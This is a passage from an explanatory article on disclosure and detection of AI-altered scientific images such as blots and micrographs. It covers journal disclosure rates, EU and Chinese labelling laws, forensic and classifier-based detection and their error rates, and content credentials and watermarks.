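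That ratio could be too high or too low. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments sections, which could miss a separate declaration of the kind Elsevier uses. Their sample also overrepresented open-access papers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) included subscription articles and found disclosures in 7.0% of Elsevier's 2025 engineering papers, 2.2% of MDPI's, 1.4% of IEEE's and Wiley's, and none of those from two chemical societies. Elsevier has a standard declaration, and according to the study, much of the difference comes from whether publishers ask for one.

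However, AI use may be more common than the ratio implies. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Kobak (2026) tracked words that chatbots use unusually often and estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. The disclosure rates in these studies are all far lower. But much of this use may be language correction that journals don't require authors to declare, so the gap may overstate how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu acknowledge that their method can't distinguish polishing from drafting.

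Much less is known about disclosure for images than for text. Only 36 of the BMJ submissions, about one in 700, disclosed AI image processing. The study had no estimate of how many authors had processed images with AI, so the compliance rate could be high or close to zero. The text detectors can't provide that estimate, because an author can write a paper without AI and still use AI to generate an image of a blot.

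Disclosures can also be incomplete. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined disclosure statements at two computer science conferences. Surveyed researchers consistently expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the statements at one conference and 77% at the other did not. The researchers also thought disclosure was more necessary for research design and analysis than for writing. An edited data image is closer to analysis, so the low rates for text may not apply to images.

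### Why honest authors might stay silent

In an Oxford University Press survey of about 2,600 researchers, reported in Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), nearly three-quarters saw a general lack of clarity about disclosing AI use. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of authors did not acknowledge the extent of their AI use.

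Image rules are especially inconsistent. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals required disclosure of AI use, but 37 allowed AI-generated images, 39 did not, and 24 stated no position. An author who discloses an AI-generated image to a journal that bans them is admitting a violation.

Authors may also fear for their reputation. He and Bu suggest that they worry about stricter review and doubts about their originality. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) includes neutral wording among its requirements for a tool that helps authors write disclosures, to reduce shame and fear. The worry has some basis. In all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), people trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than someone who didn't. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. These experiments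 covered tasks such as grading, analysis and creative work, so they don't show how a reviewer would treat a denoised micrograph.

The results suggest why an author might not disclose an edit. Suppose an author loses 1 unit of reputation by disclosing and 5 if an undisclosed edit is discovered. An author who cares only about reputation does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. Disclosure would become more attractive if detection improved or if reviewers treated a well-documented enhancement as a normal part of the method.

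Journals can make disclosure more routine by asking every author the same question. Elsevier's high disclosure rate suggests this helps, but the JAMA Network's rate of 2.7% suggests it isn't enough.

### Labelling laws in the European Union and China

Authors may also have a legal duty to label an image. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the company that provides an AI system and for the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses it professionally.

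The provider of an AI system must put a machine-readable mark on images the system generates or manipulates, unless the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A tool that adjusts brightness would normally be exempt, but one that removes a band from a gel or blot changes what the image means, even if it alters very few pixels.

The deployer must disclose that an image is AI-generated or manipulated if it is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A generated micrograph of a supposed patient sample could plausibly meet this definition, but a cartoon of a cell would not. A court might have to decide whether a generated blot resembles an "existing" object if it looks like blots in general but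 no particular one.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output, but it has no general exemption for research figures. The exemption could cover a laboratory's own denoiser. It doesn't cover a commercial image editor just because a scientist uses it.

The deployer's duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The marking duty began on the same date for new systems, but a political agreement reached in May 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

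China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must put an identifying label in the file's metadata, and a visible label on images that the service generates or significantly changes. Platforms must check for these labels, and users who post generated content must declare it. A company may supply an image without the visible label at a user's request, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record. The measures make no exception for research figures, but the rules on generative AI services don't cover an institution that develops a model for its own use and doesn't offer it to the public.

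Both laws address AI content, so neither would require a label on a blot forged with a cloning brush. A label reading "AI-generated or manipulated" also would not replace the sample caption above, because it omits what changed and where to find the original.

### What an empty disclosure means

Weaver and colleagues point out that when a paper has no disclosure, readers can't tell whether the authors used no AI, considered their use too minor to mention, chose to hide it or never thought about it. One proposal is to make every author sign a statement, including "The authors did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure."

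A statement on AI use would remind honest authors to disclose it and make it harder for dishonest authors to plead ignorance later, but it wouldn't identify the dishonest ones. Suppose that among 1,000 papers, 100 contain a legitimate AI enhancement and 10 others contain a forged image. If every honest author discloses and every forger denies using AI, readers learn about all 100 enhancements and none of the forgeries. The 10 forged papers are among the 900 that declare no AI use, so a paper in that group has a 1.1% chance of being forged, compared with 1% for any paper before disclosure.

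## Detecting altered images by eye and by software

A forger can sign a false statement about AI use, so someone has to examine the image itself. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guides for forensic laboratories, describes how to do this in *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, 2025). The examiner preserves the submitted file, works on a copy, and checks both the visible content and the structure of the image, such as its file format, metadata and noise. A journal editor often has only a figure in a PDF, which rules out some of these tests and weakens others.

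### File data and compression history

The examiner starts with the metadata stored alongside the pixels. It can include the camera model, its settings, the capture time and the software that last saved the file. A tag from an image editor shows only that the file passed through that program, and most scientific figures pass through an editor. Ordinary metadata also has no digital signature. The US forensic standards body OSAC notes in its draft *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021) that someone can change it without changing the picture.

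Missing metadata is weak evidence that an image was altered. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that journals flag submissions with no record of where the image came from. But ordinary software can drop the metadata when an author exports a figure, so this check would flag many honest authors.

JPEG compression can also reveal alterations. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and simplifies the detail in each, which can leave a faint grid. In one of SWGDE's worked examples, one part of an image has this grid and the rest shows no sign of compression. The lighting, scale and focus of that part don't match the rest either, so the examiner concludes that someone appears to have manipulated the image.

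A compression mismatch in a scientific figure may be innocent. An author might build a figure from one TIFF and two JPEGs, so a JPEG grid in a single panel means little, but a grid around a single band would need an explanation. Journals also compress figures again for publication, which can hide older traces, so an examiner should ask for the submitted file. Even the submitted file may not help if an AI editor rebuilt the whole image, because every part would then have the same compression history.

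### Matching copied regions

Software often finds copies by matching keypoints, which are distinctive spots such as the edge of a smear. It describes the surroundings of each spot as a list of numbers, searches for spots with nearly identical lists, and checks whether a single shift, rotation or change of size would line up one group with the other. If many spots line up this way, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

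Copied content is difficult to detect in blots because their bands naturally look alike. *Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) compared several methods on images that Bik's team had annotated from published papers, using a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. At finding content copied between images, a classic keypoint method called SIFT scored 0.18 on micrographs and 0.11 on blots. The paper's own trained model, Integscan, scored 0.82 on micrographs and 0.76 on blots.

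A match down to the grain shows that two regions have the same source, but not which one is the copy or whether the author mixed up two files. If the software finds no match, the image may still be false, because a newly generated band has no duplicate to find.

### Noise and frequency patterns

The random grain in a picture changes with every exposure, but a sensor also has small flaws that stay the same. Some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others:

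recorded value ≈ light × (1 + *k*) + random noise

Here *k* is a small number specific to each pixel. Examiners call the resulting pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Averaging many pictures from the same camera cancels most of the random noise and leaves the pattern.

SWGDE gives the example of police who want to know whether a seized phone took certain pictures. The examiner takes test pictures with the phone and measures how strongly their pattern correlates with the pattern in the questioned pictures. A strong correlation supports the opinion that the phone took the questioned pictures, but a weak one doesn't rule the phone out.

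An investigator could in principle use the same test to link a blot to a laboratory's imager, or to find a patch where the pattern is missing. The investigator would need test images from that machine and a figure that still has nearly all its original detail. A good match would identify the camera but would not show that it had photographed the right membrane.

In frequency analysis, software looks for regular patterns by describing the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and plotting the strength of each. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a smaller grid of numbers, which can leave a faint repeating texture that appears as peaks in the plot. However, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *SciFigDetect* that such traces are often weak or unstable in high-quality scientific figures. Harmless processing such as JPEG compression can also produce peaks, because the JPEG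 grid repeats every eight pixels.

### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier on many images labelled as real or AI-generated, adjusting it until its scores fit the labels. The software then gives each new image a single score and flags any image that scores above a threshold, often 50%. A high score means the image resembles the generated training images more than the real ones.

A classifier may rely on a difference unrelated to how the pixels were produced. For example, the GPT images in Hu and colleagues' collection originally had blank margins, so a classifier could have scored well from the margins alone. The team trimmed them, converted every image to the same format and matched the image sizes.

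Most classifiers are trained on faces and everyday photographs, which look very different from blots. Shao, Lin and colleagues point out in *GAN-Blot* (2026) that real blots often have smooth backgrounds, faint bands and blurred edges. Such a classifier, or a person used to ordinary photographs, might mistake all of these for signs of AI.

### Comparison with the original

An examiner who has the original file can compare it with the published figure to look for edits. If the author painted out the unexplained band in the earlier blot, where the band was at 215 and the background at 235, the examiner applies the author's stated brightness settings to the original, lines it up with the figure and subtracts one from the other. Rounding and compression leave small differences across the image, but the missing band appears as a band-shaped area where the difference is about 20.

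Comparing an image with its original can show exactly what changed, whichever software the author used, but it can't show that the original is genuine. In *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, Reeves-McLaren (2026) argues that a convincing instrument file is hard to fabricate because it records the state of the machine. At a large X-ray facility, the beam energy, detector response and other settings in the file must be consistent with each other and with the machine's configuration at the time. Reeves-McLaren hasn't tested how well a forger could imitate such a file, and laboratory instruments record less of this information.

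### How examiners word a conclusion

OSAC's draft lets an examiner choose among four opinions about an image's content:

- The evidence supports no manipulation or alteration.
- The examination is inconclusive.
- The evidence supports alteration but not manipulation.
- The evidence supports manipulation.

Removing a speck of dust might count as alteration but not manipulation, whereas removing the unexplained band would be manipulation. The draft defines manipulation as an edit intended to mislead, but its fourth opinion requires only that the edit misrepresent the image. The looser requirement is more practical because an examiner can't determine intent from the pixels.

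Finding no evidence of an edit doesn't prove that there was none. SWGDE allows an examiner to conclude that manipulation is unlikely, but not to rule it out. Examiners should list the features behind their opinion, state the limits of their methods, and avoid numerical probabilities that lack a proper scientific basis. A second trained person then reviews the result independently. To reduce bias, laboratories should limit the irrelevant case background that examiners hear.

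SWGDE acknowledges that a trained examiner may miss edits in a single image, and recommends examining a series of related images. For a blot, these could be other exposures of the same membrane. SWGDE also suggests asking whether a suspect had the skill and time to make the edit, but this is less useful for generative editing because typed instructions reduce the need for both. Its advice on computer-generated pictures is about skin, hair and other human features, so it doesn't apply to blots.

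An examiner who testifies in an American court may also have to state a method's error rate. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Relating to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* lists error rates among the factors judges may consider and advises examiners to expect questions about them. Researchers have only recently begun to measure error rates for detecting AI-altered blots.

### How well experts do by eye

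Luo and colleagues tested 24 active peer reviewers with PhDs and more than five years of experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. The test had 104 images, which were either western blots or pictures of tumours transplanted under the skin of mice. The reviewers knew both kinds of image well. Half the images were authentic and came from 16 published studies. The other half were copies of these that the team had altered with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 to reverse the apparent result. The team gave the reviewers no training in spotting fakes, to imitate ordinary peer review.

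The reviewers' mean accuracy was 50.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, and guessing would give 50%. On average they flagged 38.5% of the altered images and cleared 61.5% of the authentic ones. They therefore flagged 38.5% of the authentic images too, so a reviewer's suspicion said nothing about whether an image was fake. (With equal numbers of each kind, these two rates imply an accuracy of 50.0%, so the reported mean probably rests on a slightly different count.)

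Sensitivity and specificity varied much more between reviewers than accuracy did, with standard deviations of 18.9 and 17.7 points. Reviewers who caught more fakes generally also mislabeled more authentic images as fake, so they seem to have differed mainly in how readily they suspected an image.

The study covers only two kinds of image from a small number of papers. Each reviewer judged many images, so the pooled answers aren't independent. Luo and colleagues also discarded failed attempts, as a real forger presumably would, so their figures apply to successful forgeries and don't show how often an attempt succeeds. They want reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight, but they didn't test whether this helps.

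Nadiia Davydiuk, Quinn Besford and colleagues got a similar result with fully generated images in a survey published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2025. According to Chemistry World, they showed 250 scientists six pairs of microscope images of nanomaterials, each pair containing one real image and one fake. Besford and another senior team member had been unable to tell such fakes from real images. Reeves-McLaren gives the experts' accuracy as 40–51%, again about what guessing would produce. The 40% figure could mean that some fakes looked more genuine than the real images, or it could be chance if few experts answered.

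Expertise helps with crude fakes. Shao and colleagues showed generated blots to two molecular biologists and a computer vision researcher who had served on misconduct investigations, and to nine image-processing engineers with no knowledge of blots. When the images came from ControlNet, a general-purpose generator, the experts missed 9.6% of the fakes and the engineers missed 47.5%. When they came from the team's own blot generator, the experts missed 81.3% and the engineers 88.2%. Shao and colleagues don't report how often either group mistook real blots for fakes, so these figures don't measure how well they could tell the two apart.

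### What an area under the curve of 0.79 means

Luo and colleagues also ran their 104 images through three commercial detectors. They chose tools that are easy for the public to use, though these are designed mainly for general images.

| Detector | Area under the curve | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 0.790 | 0.695–0.885 |
| Is It AI | 0.733 | 0.645–0.821 |
| Illuminarty | 0.485 | 0.372–0.598 |

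A detector gives each image a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an image is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of authentic images flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores images at random.

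The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one, with ties counting as half. The 52 altered and 52 authentic images form 2,704 possible pairs, so an area of 0.790 means that AI or Not scored the altered image higher in about 2,136 of them.

An editor has a single figure, not a pair known to contain one fake, and must decide whether its score is high enough to act on. Luo and colleagues found no clearly usable threshold for routine work. The area under the curve also doesn't show what share of flags would be correct in a real set of submissions, because that depends on how common fakes are.

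The small sample makes the confidence intervals wide, so AI or Not might be a fairly good detector for such images or a poor one. Its lead over Is It AI was not statistically significant. The companies can update their detectors without notice, so the results may not apply to later versions.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 blots generated with ChatGPT 4 and 48 from papers published in 2015, before image generators of this kind existed. Gosselin cropped each blot to four lanes, then tested it again with only the two middle lanes. A blot counted as flagged if it scored above 50%. The last column of the table applies Gosselin's results to a journal where 1% of blots are fake.

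| Detector | Lanes | Fakes flagged, of 48 | Authentic blots flagged, of 48 | Share of flags that are right if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 4 | 46 | 22 | 2.1% |
| Is It AI? | 2 | 28 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Hive Moderation | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Hive Moderation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Illuminarty | 4 | 34 | 28 | 1.2% |
| Illuminarty | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.2% |

With four lanes, Is It AI? looks impressive at first, since it caught 46 of 48 fakes. Its sensitivity is 0.9583 and its specificity 0.5417. The share of its flags that are right, or positive predictive value, also depends on *p*, the share of all images that are fake:

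predictive value = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 blots, of which 100 are fake. The detector flags about 96 of the fakes. It also flags 4,537 (45.83%) of the 9,900 authentic blots, so about 2% of its 4,633 flags are correct. Gosselin's sample was small, so the true specificity (the share of authentic blots the detector doesn't flag) could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. Even at 67%, at most 3% of the flags would be correct.

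The absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. The detector leaves about 5,363 authentic blots and four fakes unflagged, so an unflagged blot has less than a 0.1% chance of being fake, assuming forgers use the same generator as Gosselin. In Luo and colleagues' test two years later, a detector of the same name had an area under the curve of 0.733, compared with 0.903 in Gosselin's four-lane test. The images also differed, since Luo's team altered real figures and Gosselin generated blots from scratch.

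A detector's score can depend on how an image is cropped. When the blots were cropped from four lanes to two, the detector Is It AI? raised 4 false alarms instead of 22, but it missed 20 fakes instead of 2.

Detection scores can mislead an editor. Illuminarty gave authentic four-lane blots a median "AI probability" of 81.1%, and generated ones 86.2%. An editor who took the first number literally would believe that a typical authentic blot was probably fake. SWGDE wants examiners to avoid unsupported probabilities of this kind.

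Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious, for example because the authors have several retractions. Doing so would raise the share of fakes among the images tested. If 30% of the blots in such papers were fake, about 47% of the blots flagged by the four-lane detector would be fake. That might justify a closer look, but more than half of the flagged blots would still be authentic.

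#### What vendors promise

Companies that sell screening software to publishers claim much lower false-alarm rates. Dror Kolodkin-Gal, who founded and runs Proofig, told Chemistry World that the company tunes its program for a very low false-positive rate, to avoid unfair accusations and too much work for editors. He acknowledged that it may miss some AI images as a result. The Chemistry World article gives no figure for the false-positive rate.

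When 1% of blots are fake and a detector's sensitivity is 95.83%, at least half of its flags are right only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1% of authentic blots. In a set of 10,000 blots, 100 of them fake, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 96 fakes and about 10 authentic blots, so about 91% of its flags would be right. But using a stricter threshold to lower the false-positive rate usually means missing more fakes. If sensitivity fell to 20%, the detector would flag 20 fakes and about 10 authentic blots. About two-thirds of its flags would be right, but it would miss 80 of the 100 fakes.

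The few public tests of Proofig suggest that it misses fakes. Mike Rossner, now an image integrity consultant, ran it on the nanomaterials article, and it caught none of the AI images. Kolodkin-Gal also ran it, and it flagged one of the figures. Shao and colleagues submitted a set of their generated blots to both Proofig and ImageTwin, and neither flagged any. These tests were small and don't show how often either program flags an authentic image.

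### Unfamiliar generators and compressed files

Three collections from 2026 test detectors on many more images.

| Collection | Contents | Unfamiliar generators | Compressed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescind | 581,865 biomedical images, of which 534,060 have synthetic edits | Not tested | Integscan did better than the rival methods |
| SciFigDetect | 72,965 real and 150,807 generated scientific figures | Average detection fell from 83% to 49%, or from 88% to 26% | The best detector's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 71.6% with light JPEG compression |
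| GAN-Blot | 45,861 generated blots and 346 authentic laboratory images | Six general detectors caught at most 31% of fakes | Not tested |

Rescind is the broadest of the three for biology. It contains blots, micrographs, ordinary photographs and plots from flow cytometry, a method for counting and sorting cells. The edits include copying, splicing and removal, some made with generative models. Nandi and Natarajan didn't test Integscan on a generator absent from its training data, but they did leave out one kind of image at a time during training. When trained without flow cytometry plots, it scored 63.4 out of 100 on them, compared with 78.9 for a model trained and tested on every kind. Part of that gap may arise because some kinds of image are harder than others. Integscan was also the most robust to compression, blur and noise, though Nandi and Natarajan show this only in a graph.

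Hu and colleagues tested detectors more directly on images from unfamiliar generators. They used figures generated by Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. Without further training, nine existing detectors recognised between 0.2% and 15.3% of the fakes. The team then trained the same nine on figures from one generator and tested them on figures from both. After training on Nano Banana figures, the detectors recognised an average of 83.3% of Nano Banana figures but only 48.7% of GPT figures. After training on GPT figures, they recognised 87.5% of GPT figures and 26.1% of Nano Banana figures.

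Training on both generators helped a lot, and the best detector, Effort, reached an average accuracy of 95.6%. But this doesn't show how well Effort would detect images from a third generator. Companies often release new image models, so journals will regularly receive images from models their detectors weren't trained on.

Effort's accuracy dropped to 71.6% when the test images were saved as JPEGs at quality 95 out of 100, a barely visible level of compression. That is close to the 66.7% a detector would score by calling every figure fake, because Hu and colleagues average the accuracy on real, GPT and Nano Banana figures. With added noise, Effort scored between 66.7% and 66.8%, which suggests that it called nearly everything fake. A publisher using such a detector on compressed figures could accuse almost every author.

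SciFigDetect has limited relevance to blots and micrographs. It includes explanatory diagrams as well as experimental figures, and nearly two-thirds of the diagrams sorted by topic concern machine learning, computer vision or AI agents. GAN-Blot contains only blots, but detectors perform no better on it. Shao and colleagues found that Effort, a detector trained on general images, flagged 18% of randomly chosen fakes but 29–34% of the real blots. Three other detectors produced few false alarms, but only because they labelled almost every blot real.

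RINE, the most sensitive general detector, caught 31% of the randomly chosen fakes and 11% of the fakes that the researchers had checked for plausibility. A forger would probably pick the more plausible images too, so the lower figure may be closer to the rate a journal would see.

Detectors built for blots did little better. One by Manjunath and colleagues separated real from fake blots in its own test set, but gave GAN-Blot's fakes scores similar to those of real blots. Shao and colleagues also ran 120 versions of a method by Cardenuto and colleagues. With real and fake blots weighted equally, the median accuracy of these versions was 49.5%, and only four exceeded 60%.

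### Detecting AI use and detecting fraud

Even a perfect AI detector would not be a fraud detector, as Shao and colleagues point out for blots. They argue that an examiner should look for patterns that no real experiment could produce, but they leave building a detector for such patterns to future work.

Most of their non-AI test images came from papers that journals had retracted or readers had publicly questioned. A detector that labels one of these images non-AI is scored as correct, even if someone pasted in its bands by hand. Gosselin took authentic blots from 2015 papers to exclude AI, but the date doesn't rule out older forms of manipulation, such as copied or painted-over bands.

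Treating every trace of AI as fraud is a mistake. A biologist who denoises a micrograph, validates the method and discloses it may have followed every rule. A detector could still flag the image, but the flag can't show whether the software changed the result.

In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 100 had a legitimate AI enhancement and 10 had a forged image. If all ten forgers used AI, a perfect AI detector would flag 110 papers, and 9% of them would contain a forgery. If five of the forgers used a cloning brush instead, the detector would flag 105 papers and miss those five. An editor could shorten the list by setting aside papers that disclosed AI use, because every honest author in this example disclosed it. In practice, many honest authors may not, so an undisclosed enhancement could still be harmless, and the editor would need the original file to find out.

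## Content credentials and watermarks

Detectors examine a finished picture for signs of how it was made. Another approach is to mark the file when someone makes or edits the picture, so that a reader can check the mark later. A content credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company's software puts into the pixels it generates.

### Hashes and signatures

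A hash is a short number that software computes from a file, and changing the file should change the number. Take three pixels from the blot discussed earlier: the strong band (40), the faint band (215) and the background (235). A toy hash multiplies them by 1, 2 and 3, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

1 × 40 + 2 × 215 + 3 × 235 = 1,175, which leaves 20

If someone paints over the faint band, its pixel becomes 235, the total becomes 1,215, and the remainder becomes 27. The new remainder shows that the image changed, but not which pixel.

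A forger can easily defeat this toy hash by also darkening the strong band from 40 to 33, which brings the remainder back to 20. Content credentials use much stronger hashes. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) gives SHA-256 as an example. It has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and its designers built it so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same value.

A hash alone isn't enough, because a forger could alter the picture and replace the old hash with a new one. A digital signature prevents this. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both are used with the number 33. To sign the hash 20, the signer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 26. To check the signature, a reader cubes 26 to get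 17,576 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 20. That matches the hash of the untouched picture but not the hash of the painted one, which is 27.

The forger would need the private key to sign 27. Anyone can work out the key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and no published method can recover the private key in a practical amount of time.

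A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact file. To find out who, the reader needs a certificate, in which a recognised authority links the public key to a named company, person or device. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites.

### What a content credential contains

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It began in 2021, when a project by Adobe merged with one by Microsoft and the BBC, and it now has more than 300 members. Its specification, *Content Credentials*, builds each record from statements called assertions. These can give the camera model, the time and place of capture, the edits, and a small preview of the picture. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard assertions, but only two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that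 ties the record to the file.

The camera or editing program gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it. The signature covers all the assertions, so nobody can delete a recorded edit without detection. A user may redact some assertions, such as a location, but the new claim must declare the redaction.

The hash covers the bytes of the file, including those that store the pixels. If a program saves the same picture with slightly different compression, the hash no longer matches, even though nobody could see a difference.

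Certificates expire, so a credential should also have a time stamp from an independent authority. The time stamp shows that the file and its record existed at a certain moment, so a reader can confirm that the signer's certificate was valid then. Without one, the credential becomes invalid when the certificate expires, which is a problem in research because a journal may take nine years to act on a suspect figure. A scientist who works offline can add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid, but it will show only that the picture existed by then and can't confirm the day of the experiment.

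Anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a forgery with them. C2PA therefore keeps a list of approved authorities that issue certificates to makers of cameras and software. A checking tool can report a credential as intact but untrusted if the signer's certificate doesn't trace to an authority on this list. C2PA opened a programme in 2025 to test products, and the certificates now record how well each product protects its keys.

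An intact, trusted credential can still contain a false statement. The action list is the signer's account of what happened, so if faulty software lists "cropped" after doing something else, the signature will still be valid. C2PA acknowledges this and doesn't claim to judge whether the information is true.

### One micrograph from capture to publication

Suppose a biologist photographs some cells with a microscope camera that signs its files, then crops the picture and exports it. The next day, the biologist uses generative fill to remove what looks like debris from a corner and exports the figure for a journal. The editing program supports credentials, and the biologist has switched them on. This is an extra step in Photoshop, which ORI notes leaves them off by default.

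| Step | What the software adds to the file |
|---|---|
| Capture | A first credential with the device, the time, the label "Digital capture sampled from real life", a preview and a hash of the captured file, signed with the camera's key |
| Crop | A second credential that identifies the captured file as its parent, lists the crop and has a hash of the cropped file, signed with the editing program's key |
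| Generative fill | A third credential that identifies the cropped file as its parent, has the label "Edited using Generative AI" and has a hash of the final file, again signed with the editing program's key |

If the biologist had made both edits before exporting, a single credential would probably have listed both. C2PA recommends creating credentials only at important moments, such as capture and export, because signing takes time and may need an internet connection.

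A reader who downloads the figure can load it into a free viewer. The viewer computes the file's hash, compares it with the hash in the third credential, and checks the signature and certificate. It can also check the signatures on the two older credentials, but not their hashes, because the reader doesn't have the files those hashes were computed from.

The reader learns from the credential that a particular camera took the picture, which was cropped and then edited with generative AI, but not whether the corner held debris or a cell. A preview might help if it is large enough. The original file would show what the camera recorded there, and its hash would show whether it is the file the camera signed. A credential is therefore much more useful when the laboratory has also kept the original.

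The record may also be vague or incomplete. A credential can state where in the picture an edit took place, and the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls for checking sites to show this. Since December 2025, the specification has recommended that software declare whether its list of actions is complete. Without this declaration, a reader can't assume that the listed edits were the only ones.

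#### If an unsupported program saves the file

Now suppose the biologist removes the debris in a program that doesn't support credentials. The program may drop the record when it saves the picture, so the reader finds no credential, as with a file that never had one. Or it may keep the old record, whose hash no longer matches the changed pixels. The viewer then reports a problem, but it would report the same problem if the program had saved the picture again without editing it.

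The biologist might later open this file in a program that supports content credentials and export it again, which creates a new and valid credential. If the broken record is still in the file, the program should note that it failed the check. If the record is gone, the new history starts with the already altered picture. C2PA accepts such gaps and suggests that people can still trust the file based on who signed it last. This may be good enough for a news photograph from a reputable agency, but it is much less useful for a micrograph, because the missing step could be the one that removed a cell.

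A camera maker's own software may not support content credentials. When Nikon introduced them on one of its cameras in 2025, it told users that neither in-camera editing nor its desktop and mobile apps could add to an image's credentials.

### How watermarks work

Watermarks survive many changes that break a credential because the signal is in the picture itself. In a simple version, software adds 2 to some pixels and subtracts 2 from the others, following a random-looking pattern that only the company knows. To look for the watermark, the company's software computes

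score = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)

where *N* is the number of pixels, *x*ᵢ is the value of a pixel, *m* is the average of the picture, and *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the pattern. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. In a marked one, it is close to 2.

Chance moves the score by about σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values and *N* is the number of pixels. If σ is 50 and the picture has a million pixels, that is 0.05, so a score of 2 is 40 times the usual chance variation. Cropping the picture to 10,000 pixels raises the chance variation to 0.5. A score of 2 is still four times that, provided the software can line up the pattern. A single generated band of 1,000 pixels would be much harder to recognise, since chance alone would often produce a score near 2.

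Commercial watermarks use more elaborate methods. The best known is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which according to ORI withstands most cropping, resizing, heavy JPEG compression, colour changes and screenshots. Google's own models apply it automatically, and Nvidia, the audio company ElevenLabs and OpenAI have adopted it too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that images from ChatGPT and its other tools would have both SynthID and C2PA credentials. The credential holds more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or file conversion. EU law now requires many providers to mark their output.

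A watermark in a blot is strong evidence that somebody put the image through a tool that adds watermarks, but not that the result is false. A biologist might have asked a chatbot only to brighten a real blot and received a marked file. An editor would have to compare the figure with the original image to find out whether any bands had changed.

OpenAI offers a public tool that checks images for signals from its own products, and Google has a separate portal for SynthID. Most other watermarks can be read only by the company that made them, so a journal might have to upload a confidential manuscript figure to several companies. OpenAI also lets organisations build its check into their own systems, which would suit a journal's submission site better than manual uploads.

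#### What each mark can show

| | Credential from a camera | Watermark from an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In the file, beside the pixels | In the pixels |
| Information | Device, time, signer and recorded edits | Little beyond the fact that a participating tool processed the image |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often still readable |
| If present and valid | Supports the claim that the image came from that camera | Shows that the image is at least partly the output of an AI tool |
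| If absent | The camera may not sign files, or a program may have removed the record | The image may be real, or it may come from a tool that adds no readable watermark |

Credentials can also disclose AI use, as with the generative fill in the micrograph, but a dishonest author can remove them. They are mainly useful in research for helping to show that genuine images are genuine.

OpenAI's tool sensibly reports no conclusion when it finds neither mark. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submitted blots are AI-generated, and 80 of those have a readable watermark. The other 20 are among 9,920 unmarked blots, so an unmarked blot has a 0.2% chance of being AI-generated. But forgers who know about watermarks will choose tools that don't add them. If only 10 of the 100 are marked, that chance rises to 0.9%, barely below the 1% chance before checking.

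### The Office of Research Integrity's guidance

ORI encourages researchers to adopt provenance tools but doesn't endorse any particular product. One reason it gives is that a scientist facing a false accusation could use a credential to show that an image came from a specific instrument at a specific time. It also lists four limits of these tools.

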